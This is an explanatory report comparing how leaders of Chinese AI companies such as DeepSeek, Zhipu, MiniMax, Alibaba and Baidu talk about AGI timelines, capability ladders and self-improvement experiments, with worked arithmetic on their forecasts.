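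Chen and Liang also differ in tone. Chen called himself a pessimist about society and wanted technology companies to warn people whose jobs were at risk. According to ChinaTalk, the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang's meeting with investors.

At the same conference a year later, on 3 November 2026, the DeepSeek engineer Gao Xi said that the company's opponent in AI was "the passing time", not other developers. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* reports that DeepSeek had just released the software that runs its models for customers, partly to help AGI arrive sooner. Gao thought nobody would care which company built AGI once it existed. He didn't say when AGI might arrive.

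### Honest uncertainty, or a follower's interest?

Liang may give no date because he doesn't know when AGI will come. He thinks it depends on a discovery that nobody has made, and the timing of discoveries is hard to predict. He was speaking privately to investors, who might have liked to hear that AGI was two years away, and he still gave no date. The table of his other forecasts supports this reading, because he was willing to give dates for chips, data and ordinary model improvements.

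However, he was under less pressure to impress investors than most founders. He supplied about 40% of the money himself, and he told investors that selling access to DeepSeek's existing models could support a listed company even if AI stopped improving. So his silence about dates is weaker evidence of unusual honesty than it would be from a founder who badly needed the cash.

The less flattering explanation is that DeepSeek benefits from a long race. ChinaTalk observes that a follower has an interest in hoping "that the race remains far from over". Liang told investors that DeepSeek was roughly one to two years behind the American leaders, with about a twentieth of their computing power. If AGI were two years away and needed only bigger versions of today's models, DeepSeek would have little chance of building it first. Its chances look much better if, as Liang believes, AGI needs a new idea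 that takes few chips to find. He even sees an advantage in being behind, because it gives DeepSeek more time to find cleverer methods.

That belief is convenient for DeepSeek, but others share it. Nadella, whose company has far more computing power, agreed in 2025 that a single widely used model with continual learning could win the whole market. Liang also told investors things he would probably have left out if he were trying to make the race look long. If AI speeds up AI research, the company with the best AI should pull further ahead, which would hurt a company that is behind. And in 2024, when DeepSeek was also behind and short of chips, he said that AGI might be only two years away.

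Honest uncertainty explains more of what he has said than self-interest does, although his interests may still affect which route seems plausible to him. Either way, his confidence that DeepSeek will succeed is harder to justify. If solving continual learning really is a matter of luck, keeping the team together gives DeepSeek more chances to find the answer but can't guarantee it.

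## What horizons do Zhipu, Moonshot and other Chinese startups state?

Among the leaders of China's other AI startups, only Kai-Fu Lee, who founded 01.AI, puts years on his forecasts. In December 2024 he endorsed an estimate that AGI would arrive around 2030, and in February 2026 he expected that within two to three years AI would be able to do 90% of human tasks. The leaders of Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax all say they are working towards AGI but don't name a year for it.

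Like Liang Wenfeng at DeepSeek, these startups mostly describe steps toward AGI rather than giving dates. Zhipu and MiniMax each have a *ladder*, a list of levels that they expect AI to reach in order. MiniMax makes language, video and audio models, and 01.AI now sells AI mainly to large companies.

### Zhipu

Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, came closest to a forecast in September 2025, when the company released its GLM-4.6 model. A week earlier, Sam Altman had predicted that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. Reuters reports that Zhang found the concept of superintelligence too vague for a specific timeline. He thought reaching human intelligence by 2030 might mean "surpassing humans in one or several aspects", while AI would probably still fall far short in many others.

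The first half of that forecast is very safe, because a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. The second half could be wrong, since it implies that AI in 2030 will still have many serious weaknesses.

Zhang's forecast rules out AGI by 2030 under some definitions but not others. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, he describes a behavioural definition, which judges a system by what it does rather than how it works, and counts AI as AGI once it reaches "the average human level across various capabilities". Suppose an ordinary person scores 100 on each of ten abilities, and an AI scores 180 on five of them and 20 on the other five. The AI also averages 100, but it is far worse than the person at half of the abilities. Zhang's forecast puts AGI after 2030 if AGI requires at least 100 on every ability, but is compatible with AGI by then if only the average matters.

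Zhang called this definition "one view" and said that Zhipu has its own. He thinks people will very likely achieve AGI if they define it sensibly, and that the real question is how long it will take, but he gave no estimate. He also recalled that early AI researchers promised general AI within 20 years and that the disappointment contributed to the first "AI winter", a long slump in funding.

Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, has been more ambitious but no more specific. On 8 January 2026, the day Zhipu's shares started trading in Hong Kong, he told staff the company aimed to become a global leader in large language models that year, according to TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Targets Global Leadership in 2026* (2026). Two days later he spoke at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit that Zhipu hosted with Tsinghua University. He called AGI "very long-term, which makes it precisely worth investing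 in", according to ChinaTalk's translation, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

Tang listed three areas where people still far exceed AI models. People combine sight, sound and touch into one picture of the world, have several kinds of memory and keep learning, and can reflect on themselves. He was "very confident" that 2026 would bring major new paradigms, perhaps in continual learning or memory. Liang told DeepSeek's investors that continual learning was still unsolved in May.

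In July 2026, Tang announced what he called the "Touch High" plan in an internal memo. Zhipu would put AGI research ahead of short-term revenue. "Anything short of the summit is failure", he wrote, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The plan has four lines of research:

- **Long tasks.** AI should handle large engineering projects, not only instant answers.
- **Autonomous agents.** Teams of "digital employees" should debate, review each other's code and divide up resources.
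- **Self-training.** Models should create new knowledge by working with and against each other.
- **Safety.** Limits on the models should get stronger as the models do. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) adds that this includes mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its decisions.

Tang's ambition clearly grew between January and July, but it's hard to find a change in his forecast. In the memo he described AGI as the next step after machines that understand and reason, which sounds closer than "very long-term" but could still mean twenty years away.

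Zhipu's definition of AGI has also become more demanding than the one Zhang described. Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) defines AGI as "the sum total of human intelligence", which should eventually produce original knowledge on a par with the theory of relativity. This is close to Musk's "smarter than all humans combined" plus Hassabis's Einstein Test. An AI as good as an average person at everything would fall far short of it. Even if Zhipu's leaders expected the technology to advance as fast as before, this definition would push back their AGI date.

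The announcement also has the best evidence that Zhipu's AI is speeding up its own development. An agent based on the GLM-5.3 model helped engineers rewrite the software that runs a newer model on Chinese chips, which halved the time they needed to develop certain components. Zuckerberg's 2025 letter about "glimpses" of self-improvement had no such details. But Zhipu admits that many engineers still take part in the work, and faster software for running a model doesn't make the model smarter.

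It's too early to tell whether Zhipu has put research ahead of revenue. In the six months before the memo, its revenue grew fivefold to 954 million yuan ($142 million), while it spent more than twice that on research and development and lost about 2.1 billion yuan. Zhipu had also just raised $4 billion in a share sale, according to The Next Web's *MiniMax’s CEO won’t take a salary until AGI*. That money made it much easier to tell staff not to worry about short-term sales.

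### Moonshot

Moonshot's founder Yang Zhilin, a former student in Tang's lab, thinks AGI may not be an event. "AGI may be a direction. It may not be a certain step", he says in an interview summarised in The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook*. The newsletter presents the interview as new in 2026, but it probably dates from 2025, because Yang discusses Kimi K2, a model from July 2025, as Moonshot's latest. The quotations look machine-translated, since one has "Cloud" in place of "Claude".

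Yang says that models already beat 99% of people in mathematics and programming contests, and that these successes came one at a time, without AGI arriving overnight. He compares the work to climbing a snowy mountain that may have no end, and says he hopes it doesn't.

Yang may well be right that there won't be a clear moment when AGI arrives, but nobody can check a forecast that gives only a direction. An undated claim such as "AGI is coming" at least becomes true if AGI appears, but on Yang's view there is no particular event to wait for. He could still forecast milestones, just as a doctor can estimate when a child will reach 150 centimetres even though no single day makes her tall.

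In February 2024, Yang did give some forecasts of this kind, in an interview translated as ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. He divided the technology for AGI into three layers:

1. **Scaling.** Developers train ever larger models to predict the next token. All the companies share this layer.
2. **Two unsolved problems.** A model needs a general way to represent everything, including a 3D world or all the files on a hard drive. It also has to produce its own training data, so that it can keep improving on electricity alone.
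3. **Abilities that depend on solving those problems.** These include planning, acting as an agent and handling very long inputs.

The layers describe which technologies depend on which, not stages that AI passes through in order. Yang measured progress by *context length*, the amount of material a model can take in at once. It had grown from about five words in a system a decade earlier to hundreds of thousands of tokens in 2024, and he expected it to keep growing exponentially. He said that with a context of a billion tokens, "the problems we face today would no longer be problems."

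That is nearly a forecast. Getting from 250,000 tokens to a billion takes 12 doublings, so context length would reach a billion in early 2030 if it doubled every six months, or in early 2036 if it doubled every year. Yang didn't say how fast he expected it to double.

In practice, context length hardly grew. The business magazine Caixin reports that Moonshot's Kimi chatbot could already take in two million Chinese characters in early 2024, which is probably more than a million tokens. In January 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team described extending its models' context past a million tokens, with several million in internal tests. In August 2026, Zhipu still found a million tokens difficult to support on Chinese chips. AI became far more capable over the same period, so context length turned out to be a poor measure of the distance to AGI.

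Yang was more accurate about training. He expected that in 2025 and 2026 most of a model's computing would go into data the model had generated itself. Developers have moved in that direction by putting more of their computing into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. He also said this might take ten times as much computing as the rest of training, but companies don't publish the figures needed to check that.

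By his AGI-Next talk in January 2026, Yang was describing Moonshot's progress in terms of agents. ChinaTalk reports that Kimi K2 could use tools for two to three hundred steps in a row. Yang also quoted Kimi telling him that people should keep developing AGI because stopping would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilization. That argument has no bearing on when AGI will arrive.

The lack of a date doesn't seem to have deterred investors. Moonshot's valuation rose from about $8 billion to $50 billion in roughly six months of 2026, while it prepared to list in Hong Kong.

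### MiniMax

MiniMax's founder and chief executive, Yan Junjie, said in July 2025 that AGI is bound to happen, according to TMTPost's *AI Will Become More Accessible, and AGI Is Inevitable, Says MiniMax CEO* (2025). A year later, he told staff that he would take no salary "until the day we achieve AGI". He also promised to give employees 4% of the company from his own holdings over four years, and to put another 1% into a fund for open-source projects.

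The salary pledge is weak evidence that Yan expects AGI soon. As The Next Web points out, a founder's wealth is in shares, so giving up a salary costs him little. He could afford to make the same promise whether he expected AGI in 2028 or in 2045. The reports of the memo also don't mention who would decide that MiniMax had achieved AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI spent years negotiating the same question when billions of dollars depended on it.

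MiniMax needed good news that day because its shares had lost about 80% of their value since March, its new M3 model had struggled to attract developers, and it was trying to raise about $2 billion. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, one day after Zhipu's, according to MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026). China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) reports that both companies also want to list in mainland China, partly to pay for computing power and training.

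Mars Xue, a vice president at MiniMax, gave the clearest account of what the company means by AGI in a speech at Fudan University's Shanghai Forum. The university published the speech in July 2026, but Xue mentions an Nvidia conference "last month", so he probably gave it in April. Xue (2026) defines AGI as "an agent capable of passing generalized Turing Tests". MiniMax extends Turing's test beyond conversation to images, video and sound, which is why it builds video and audio models as well as language models.

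Xue also described five levels:

| Level | What the AI can do | When, according to Xue |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Chat and answer simple questions | When ChatGPT launched, about three years earlier |
| L2 | Reason before it answers | 2025 |
| L3 | Plan a task and deliver the finished result | Very close in coding, approaching in other fields |
| L4 | Innovate | No date |
| L5 | Run a complex organization, like a group's chief executive | No date |

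These closely resemble the five levels OpenAI introduced in 2024. It isn't clear where AGI belongs among MiniMax's levels. Most people have never made a scientific discovery or run a large company, so an AI could pass for a person in every medium without reaching L4 or L5. By MiniMax's definition, AGI could therefore arrive well before AI reaches L5.

Even the dates for levels that AI has already reached are uncertain. In December 2024, Zhipu's chief operating officer, Zhang Fan, described an older Zhipu ladder whose second level was complex problem-solving, and he thought OpenAI's o1 model showed that ability (QbitAI, 2024). Xue, however, dates reasoning models to 2025. Companies that disagree about when AI learned to reason will probably find it much harder to agree on when it learned to innovate.

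Xue did give a horizon for office work. He thought that by the end of 2025 AI had become good enough at coding to speed up its own development, and he expected a similar effect in other areas, such as making presentations, within one to two years, or between April 2027 and April 2028. He expected models to reach "top-notch professional capabilities" quickly in work done online. Suleyman's February 2026 forecast for white-collar tasks was similar and covered roughly the first half of 2027. Suleyman called this level of capability professional-grade AGI, while Xue placed it in the middle of a ladder.

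### 01.AI

The headline of an article by Sun (2024), *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee*, puts AGI in late 2031. In the transcript below it, Lee doesn't mention seven years. He cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that AGI might arrive around 2030, which he calls "quite reliable".

As Lee explains it, Epoch AI assumed that reaching AGI would take another improvement as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. OpenAI released those models in 2019 and 2023, so the same pace would have led to AGI in 2027, and the estimate of 2030 allows for slower progress. The weak point is the assumption that one more such improvement would be enough.

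Lee doubted that AI would ever do everything people can. He had also told 01.AI's researchers to avoid overly ambitious AGI experiments and concentrate on fast, cheap models, so he was forecasting something he expected other companies to build.

Kai-Fu Lee later defined AGI more precisely as AI that does 90% of tasks better than 90% of people. AiNews' *Kai-Fu Lee Says 2026 Will Be the Year of AI Agents* reports this definition from a TED AI event. In *AI will surpass 90% of people in five years*, from Kyrgyzstan's state news agency Kabar, Lee says AGI in this sense is about five years away.

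In February 2026, Kai-Fu Lee discussed AI on Chinese television with the scholar Changjian Jiang. According to an English summary, *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE* (Li, 2026), Lee predicted that AI that can complete 90% of human tasks will emerge in the next two to three years, or between February 2028 and February 2029. That is one or two years earlier than his previous date of "around 2030".

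The threshold probably dropped as well, because "completing" a task is easier than doing it better than nine people out of ten. An AI that writes an adequate legal letter has completed the task, even if most lawyers would have written a better one. So Lee may have become more optimistic, or he may just have been describing an earlier milestone.

An AI that can do 90% of tasks would be unable to do many whole jobs. If every job consists of ten tasks, and the tasks the AI can't do are spread randomly across jobs, it could do all ten in only about 35% of jobs (0.9¹⁰). If it fails only at physical tasks, it could do every office job but couldn't do a plumber's job.

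In 2017 Lee said that AI would probably replace half of human jobs, and he later set the deadline at ten years, or about 2027. Fortune (2024) reports that in March 2024 he called the prediction "uncannily accurate". With about a year to go, AI has replaced far fewer than half of all jobs. Lee could reply that he meant AI would be *able* to replace them.

His shortest horizons are for large companies, the customers 01.AI is pursuing. In July 2026, Caixin's *Kai-Fu Lee Says AI Will Soon Reshape Corporate Reporting and Management* (2026) reported that he expected AI to transform financial reporting and management at large companies within a year, and that companies that don't adapt risk becoming obsolete within three. He may well believe this, but a one-year deadline also gives executives a reason to sign a contract.

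### How a ladder differs from a date

Readers know when to check a dated forecast, but often not what to look for. A ladder of AI capabilities can describe what AI will learn to do next, but a company that publishes one can never be late because the ladder has no dates.

Zhipu's 2026 ladder is the best one to examine because the company describes the obstacle that AI has to overcome for every step up. The last column of the table adds a test that outsiders could run.

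| Level | What the AI delivers | Obstacle, according to Zhipu | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | A single answer | None given | None needed |
| Coding | Code that runs | People must be able to verify the result | Does the code pass tests the AI hasn't seen? |
| Agent | A finished task with many steps | Long-term planning and recovering from errors | How many day-long projects does it finish without help? |
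| Co-work | Work that a professional can review | Professionals must be willing to review it instead of redoing it | Do professionals save time overall? |
| Autonomous AI | Continuous work towards long-term goals, without supervision | The AI must judge whether its own work is correct | How many of its own mistakes does it miss over several months? |

Zhipu considers the coding level complete. It has started to test co-work in cybersecurity, while law and other fields are at an early stage.

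Suppose a lawyer needs six hours to draft a contract and one hour to check a draft from an AI. If the draft is bad, she throws it away and spends six hours writing her own. Let *p* be the share of drafts that are good enough. With the AI, a contract takes her 1 + 6(1 − *p*) hours on average, which is less than six if *p* is above about 17%. But if checking takes five hours, because she has to look up every clause, *p* has to be above about 83%.

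The same AI could therefore reach the co-work level in one profession and not in another, depending on how quickly people can find its mistakes. This may be why Zhipu's furthest progress outside coding is in cybersecurity, where an expert can often confirm a security flaw by triggering it. Zhipu has worked with security teams to find 2,436 suspected flaws in widely used software, which it sends to national databases and the software's makers for confirmation. These findings are better evidence than a benchmark score that Zhipu reports itself.

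The autonomous level needs a much longer test, because a successful one-week trial would show very little about whether an AI could run a department for a year. Under LeCun's compounding-error formula, an AI that misses a mistake in 1% of its tasks has a 74% chance of missing none in 30 tasks, but only a 5% chance of missing none in 300.

Companies can also change their ladders. The top level of Zhipu's 2024 ladder was AI that surpasses humans and can investigate the laws of nature and the origin of the world. The top level of its 2026 ladder is AI that works without supervision, which a competent but unoriginal system could do. The 2026 levels are types of product, most with a rough market size, from $100 billion for chat to $5 trillion for co-work. Zhipu could reach the top level and still be far from AGI as the company now defines it.

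A ladder of levels doesn't give a date, because the levels may not be evenly spaced. On MiniMax's ladder, AI took about three and a half years to get from L1 to roughly L3, so at the same speed it would reach L5 in late 2029. But the step from finishing a task to inventing something new could take longer than the step from chatting to reasoning. To make a real forecast, a company would have to attach a year and a test to a level. For example, Zhipu could predict that by the end of 2027, most lawyers in a trial of its AI will save time by reviewing the contracts it drafts instead of writing their own.

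## How do Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance differ on timing?

Baidu's founder and chief executive, Robin Li, is the only leader at the four companies known to have estimated when AGI will arrive. In May 2024 he said it was more than ten years away. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, is certain that AGI is coming and has described a path from there to superintelligence, but the only year in his roadmap is for data centres. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, calls AI a "long-term game". ByteDance's leaders aren't known to have given a date.

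Wu, Li and Yao disagree less about timing than about what AI lacks now. Someone who expected AGI around 2036 and superintelligence long after that could agree with all three. But Wu thinks AI needs far more computing power, Li thinks it needs profitable uses, and Yao thinks it needs better problems to work on.

### Alibaba's three stages

Wu presented his roadmap on 24 September 2025 at Apsara, Alibaba Cloud's annual conference in Hangzhou. He defined AGI as a system with "human-like general cognitive abilities" and said that achieving it "now appears inevitable", according to the English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), an essay with a second translation, renders the claim as "a certainty" and calls the speech the first serious promotion of superintelligence by a major Chinese technology company.

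Wu described AGI as only a beginning. Its purpose, he said, is to free people from 80% of their routine work. Superintelligence would go beyond human thinking, improve itself, and solve problems in medicine, materials and energy. He expects AI to get there in three stages:

| Stage | What AI does | What marks the start of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emergence of intelligence | Learns from people, using the knowledge they have put online | Models can hold a conversation and begin to reason |
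| 2. Autonomous action | Assists people, by working towards goals they set | Models can use tools |
| 3. Self-iteration | Surpasses people | Models learn from raw data about the world and improve themselves |

Wu placed the industry in the second stage. The first two stages are fairly easy to tell apart, because a model in the first can only describe how to book a flight, while one in the second can book it. Agents in 2025 mostly handled short, standard tasks, and Wu thought they needed to get much better at coding to take on long ones. He called that improvement a necessary step towards AGI, so he evidently didn't think AGI had arrived.

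It is harder to tell where the third stage begins, because Wu set two conditions for it. The first is access to raw data. He thinks AI progressed fastest in writing, mathematics and coding because people have written down everything that matters in those fields. In other fields, AI mostly gets summaries. For example, a car company planning next year's model relies on customer surveys, and Wu thinks an AI with all the data from the cars themselves could design a far better car. Yann LeCun also thinks text contains too little about the world, but he concludes that the industry needs a different kind of model. Wu expects large models to keep improving once they have the data.

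The second condition is self-learning, in which Wu expects models to build their own training infrastructure, improve the flow of data into it and upgrade their own design. They would also learn continually, with every interaction adjusting them slightly. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026 that nobody had a working method for continual learning. Wu's third stage therefore depends on at least one discovery that hadn't been made when he described it, and he didn't estimate how long it would take.

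### The one date in the roadmap

The only future year in Wu's speech is 2032. By then he expected Alibaba Cloud's data centres worldwide to use ten times as much energy as in 2022. That is average growth of about 26% a year (10^(1/10) ≈ 1.26), or a doubling every three years.

Wu said this investment would help "welcome the era of ASI", but 2032 is not a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. A cloud company could reasonably plan for 26% annual growth whether it expected superintelligence in 2030 or in 2060, as long as customers kept buying more computing. Energy use is also a poor guide to how much AI people are using. In the same speech, Wu said that token consumption was doubling every two to three months, which would make it grow 16 to 64 times in a year.

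Wu sounded more cautious six weeks later at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (Zhang, 2025) includes a transcript of Wu's speech. He now called the second stage the transition toward AGI and placed the industry "at its very beginning". The third stage, he said, "remains far in the future". The transcript doesn't support the claim in Zhang's introduction that Wu said AGI is already "a present reality".

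He also said he was confident that China could meet a government goal of fully entering a new stage of an intelligent economy and society by 2035. That goal is about how widely the country uses AI, so China could meet it with AI well short of AGI, or miss it even if AGI existed, if businesses were slow to adopt it.

It's hard to tell whether Wu changed his mind between the two speeches. In September he said that the path to superintelligence was becoming clearer, but not that superintelligence was close. "Far in the future" is still the closest he has come to giving a timeline.

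### A thousand times as much thinking

At the next Apsara conference, on 22 September 2026, Wu estimated that machines do less than 3% as much thinking as people, and predicted that they would eventually do 1,000 times as much as people. Machines would then do 99.9% of all thinking, about the share of physical work that he believes they already do (Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold*).

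Wu didn't say when. Getting from 3% to 1,000 times takes growth of about 33,000 times, or 15 doublings, if the amount of human thinking stays the same. The date depends almost entirely on how fast machine thinking doubles:

| Machine thinking doubles every | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.5 years | Early 2029 |
| 3 months | 3.75 years | Mid-2030 |
| 1 year | 15 years | 2041 |
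| 3 years | 45 years | 2071 |

The first two rows use the growth in token consumption that Wu gave in 2025. The last row uses the planned growth in Alibaba's energy use and assumes, far too pessimistically, that the amount of thinking per unit of energy never increases. Wu's forecast is compatible with every row.

Like Musk's forecasts about the sum of all human intelligence, it measures quantity regardless of quality. Wu also expects better thinking and imagines millions of AI scientists and experts in every specialized field, but he didn't give a date for them either.

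Wu argues for building now by comparing AI to electricity. Around 1900, he said, many electrical appliances were starting to enter homes, but all the electricity the world generated in a year would meet only two hours of today's demand (李, 2026, *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* ["To supply 1,000 times as much machine thinking as people do, Alibaba plans three things"]). Whatever people went on to invent, someone first had to build the power stations. Wu compares AI coding to the early light bulb, which was useful but mostly replaced something people already had. He thinks the products that will define the age of machine intelligence don't exist yet.

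The comparison supports building a lot of capacity eventually, but it doesn't show how much to build by 2032. Power stations built in 1900 could run for decades, while AI chips go out of date within a few years, so building AI capacity too early costs much more.

Wu also set a new target for that year of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Alibaba hasn't said that this is the 2025 plan in different units, but if it is, the company would have had about 2 gigawatts in 2022.

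### Has Alibaba reached its third stage?

At the same conference, Alibaba announced that one of its models had helped to improve itself. Alibaba (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Max ran by itself for over a month and completed 33 cycles of improvement. Liu Dayiheng, who leads the Qwen language models, explained the process, which the Chinese site 锌产业 describes in more detail:

1. The model looked through test logs and users' feedback to find what it was bad at.
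2. It set up a process to generate training data for those weaknesses.
3. It designed experiments and worked out what had gone wrong in them.
4. It tried the data on small models first, and only the data that helped went into training the large one.

The new version scored 45 on an independent index of AI ability, up from 40. Some of the gain came from training methods other than self-improvement, and Alibaba didn't say how much. Even if all of it came from self-improvement, the average gain would be only 0.15 points per cycle. The average also can't show whether later cycles achieved more than earlier ones, which would matter for a timeline.

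In a second experiment, the model adapted the software that runs a smaller Qwen model to a chip it had never worked with, and nearly doubled the amount of work each copy could do. In a third, it spent more than 60 hours designing a component that carries data around a chip, and reduced its area by 42%. These gains could in turn help AI development, because cheaper computing allows more experiments.

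This is much stronger evidence than the "glimpses" of self-improvement in Zuckerberg's 2025 letter, but it covers only part of Wu's third stage. Of the three jobs he listed under self-learning, the model had clearly done one, improving the flow of training data. Its work on the new chip was about running a model rather than training one, and Alibaba didn't report that the model had redesigned its own architecture. The model also wasn't learning continually. It prepared a batch of data for the next round of training, much as human engineers do. The logs and feedback came from people using Qwen on a computer, not from direct access to raw data about the physical world.

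Alibaba describes self-improvement as its path to superintelligence, and its planned Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 models as steps on that path. The two models should have 5 to 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but Alibaba gave no release dates for them. Qwen 4 was in training at the time, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November.

Zheng Bo, a technical vice president at Alibaba, gave a deadline for a technical milestone. He predicted that within three years, or by September 2029, a single model would be able to generate images, video and music and also understand the world, according to Beijing Business Today. It will be easy to check whether a model can generate all three, but "understand the world" is vague.

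### Baidu's ten years

Robin Li said at the VivaTech conference in Paris in May 2024 that AGI, by which he meant AI as smart as a person, was more than ten years away. He reasoned that the best models of the day were far below that level and that nobody knew how to reach it. He complained that AI was improving too slowly, not too fast. News reports contrasted his forecast with Musk's prediction the month before that AI would be smarter than any one person by the end of 2025.

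In October 2024, Li said AI would take 10 to 30 years to displace human jobs, which means 2034 to 2054. This is consistent with his separate AGI forecast if AI reaches human level in the mid-2030s and employers then take up to two decades to adopt it.

He has never thought AI must reach human level before it changes how people work. In March 2024 he predicted that programming would disappear as an occupation because everyone would be able to do it, according to a headline on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

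Li doesn't appear to have publicly replaced his 2024 forecast. In February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek's success surprised the industry, he told an audience in Dubai, "You don't know when and where the innovation comes" (Fortune (2025)). He was arguing that companies have to keep investing while the technology changes this fast. But the remark is in tension with his forecast of "more than ten years". If nobody can predict when an innovation will come, he can't be very sure that the one AGI needs won't come within five years.

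Since then, Li has talked mostly about using AI. At Baidu's annual conference in November 2025, he urged companies to build AI into their operations so that intelligence would raise productivity instead of being a cost (Pandaily's *Baidu's Robin Li* (2025)). He told Time in January 2026 that applications matter more than chips or models alone. He also contrasted China's practical approach with America's pursuit of AGI, which he compared to the Manhattan Project, according to the abstract of Campbell (2026), *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*.

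In May 2026, Li proposed counting daily active agents, meaning AI agents that do useful work on a given day, rather than counting tokens as Wu does. An agent that fails nine times before finishing a task might use ten times as many tokens as one that succeeds on the first try. Wu's measure would treat that as ten times as much machine thinking, while Li's would count each agent once. Li's measure also has a flaw, since an agent can be active every day without doing anything worth paying for.

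In November 2026, Baidu CEO Robin Li said that AI's next phase would require companies to redesign how they work (TechNode's *Baidu’s Robin Li says AI’s next phase is the “intelligent organization”* (2026)). Five days later, at a summit of Asia-Pacific business leaders in Shenzhen, he warned that fears of an AI bubble could come true if heavy spending doesn't raise companies' profits (AsiaOne's *Baidu CEO says AI investment must deliver profits to avoid bubble* (2026)). He accepted that the technology had advanced very quickly over three years. But according to Yicai's Chinese report of the event, he said most companies hadn't seen clear growth in revenue or profit from using it.

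Li hasn't withdrawn his forecast. It can't be confirmed until May 2034, but the arrival of AGI before then would prove it wrong. The forecast has already done better than Musk's, which reporters compared it with.

Li's first reason has weakened a lot, because models are now much closer to human ability than they were in May 2024. They often finish a day's programming work without help, and in November 2026 Levent Alpöge released the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Li's second reason has held up better. In 2026 Liang still didn't know how to make a model that learns continually, and LeCun still thought the industry's main approach was wrong. Li's "more than ten years" also dates from May 2024, so as of December 2026 he was ruling out AGI for only about another seven and a half years.

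### Tencent's long-term game

Tencent's leaders were in no hurry even when ChatGPT was new. At the company's annual meeting in May 2023, its founder and chief executive, Pony Ma, compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and said that over such a long period, producing the light bulb a month earlier doesn't matter much. He thought some companies were rushing, and he argued for taking time over the foundations. Three years later, Wu also used the light bulb as an example, but to argue for building as much as possible.

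Yao Shunyu took charge of Tencent's Hunyuan models after joining from OpenAI in December 2025. On 5 June 2026, he discussed Tencent's plans on stage with Dowson Tong, who runs its cloud business. Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* has a transcript translated by Google's Gemini, so the exact wording may differ from what they said.

Tong asked whether Tencent was too slow. Yao replied that the answer depends on two judgements. The first is whether AI is a short-term or a long-term game. He described people in Silicon Valley who think everyone will be unemployed in a year or two and plan to make money quickly and retire. He said Tencent believes AI is only getting started, and he compared 2026 to the 1970s, when the personal computer was new.

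The second judgement is whether one company will win everything. Yao expects AI to become more varied, with plenty of room left in areas such as robotics and models that handle images and sound. Both of his answers make Tencent's slowness less of a problem, because a slow company can survive a long race with many winners but not a short race with only one.

Yao's claim would be wrong if almost everyone were unemployed by June 2028. But few people expect that, and even many who think AGI is close do not. Suleyman expects AI to exceed people at many office tasks by 2028 but denies that this means mass unemployment. The comparison with the 1970s suggests a long period of change, since personal computers didn't reach half of American homes until about 2000. It doesn't imply a date for AGI, because computers were still spreading gradually through homes long after the technology worked.

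Yao has underestimated the pace of AI before, which is a reason to treat "long-term" with some caution. He helped to develop ReAct, an early method for getting language models to act as agents by alternating between reasoning and using tools. When he first connected a model to Wikipedia in 2022, he thought the idea would change things in five or ten years, but he told Tong that it happened faster. He also said that maybe he "still didn't think big enough" about the value of AI able to solve the software problems in SWE-bench, a coding test he helped to create. He had thought it might be worth tens or hundreds of billions, and now thinks in trillions.

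Yao thinks the most important task is to build "a long-term, AGI-based organization in China". He wants it to balance basic model training, products that are valuable to people, and research into new approaches, which he thinks Chinese companies do too little of. Unlike Liang, he didn't name a missing discovery that AGI depends on. He argued that AI's methods have become general enough to work on almost anything, so the hard part is choosing what to use them for. Tencent's many products help with this by showing what people want done and supplying the background information an AI needs to do it.

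That is a plan for becoming better at AI over many years. It would make sense if AGI were twenty years away, and probably also if AGI were five years away, so the plan doesn't indicate which Yao expects.

### ByteDance

ByteDance has shown its interest in AGI mainly through how it organizes research. In January 2025, Chinese media reported that the company had formed a group called Seed Edge for long-term AGI research, with more freedom than its product teams to pursue uncertain ideas. The next month, its chief executive, Liang Rubo, made pursuing the upper limit of intelligence one of the company's main goals for the year. Wu Yonghui, a former Google researcher, now leads its AI work (Sina).

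Reaching the upper limit of intelligence is an even vaguer goal than reaching AGI, because nobody knows where the limit is. None of Liang Rubo, Wu Yonghui and ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, is known to have given a date for AGI. This is less certain than the conclusion about Alibaba, whose chief executive set out his views in full in public speeches. ByteDance's leaders share much of their thinking with their staff, so one of them could have given a date that never became widely known.

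In January 2024, Liang Rubo told ByteDance staff that the company hadn't started discussing GPT models until 2023, although the better AI startups had launched between 2018 and 2021. He was worried that ByteDance had been slow to notice a change in technology, and it can react faster next time without knowing when AGI will arrive.

### Four businesses, four ways of talking about time

| Company | Main businesses | Leaders' position on AGI or superintelligence | Date for AGI | Other dates |
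|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud computing | AGI is certain, and superintelligence is far in the future | None | Over 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 |
| Baidu | Search and advertising | AGI is a long way off, and useful applications matter more | After May 2034 | Jobs displaced between 2034 and 2054 |
| Tencent | Social media and games | AI is a long-term game | None | None |
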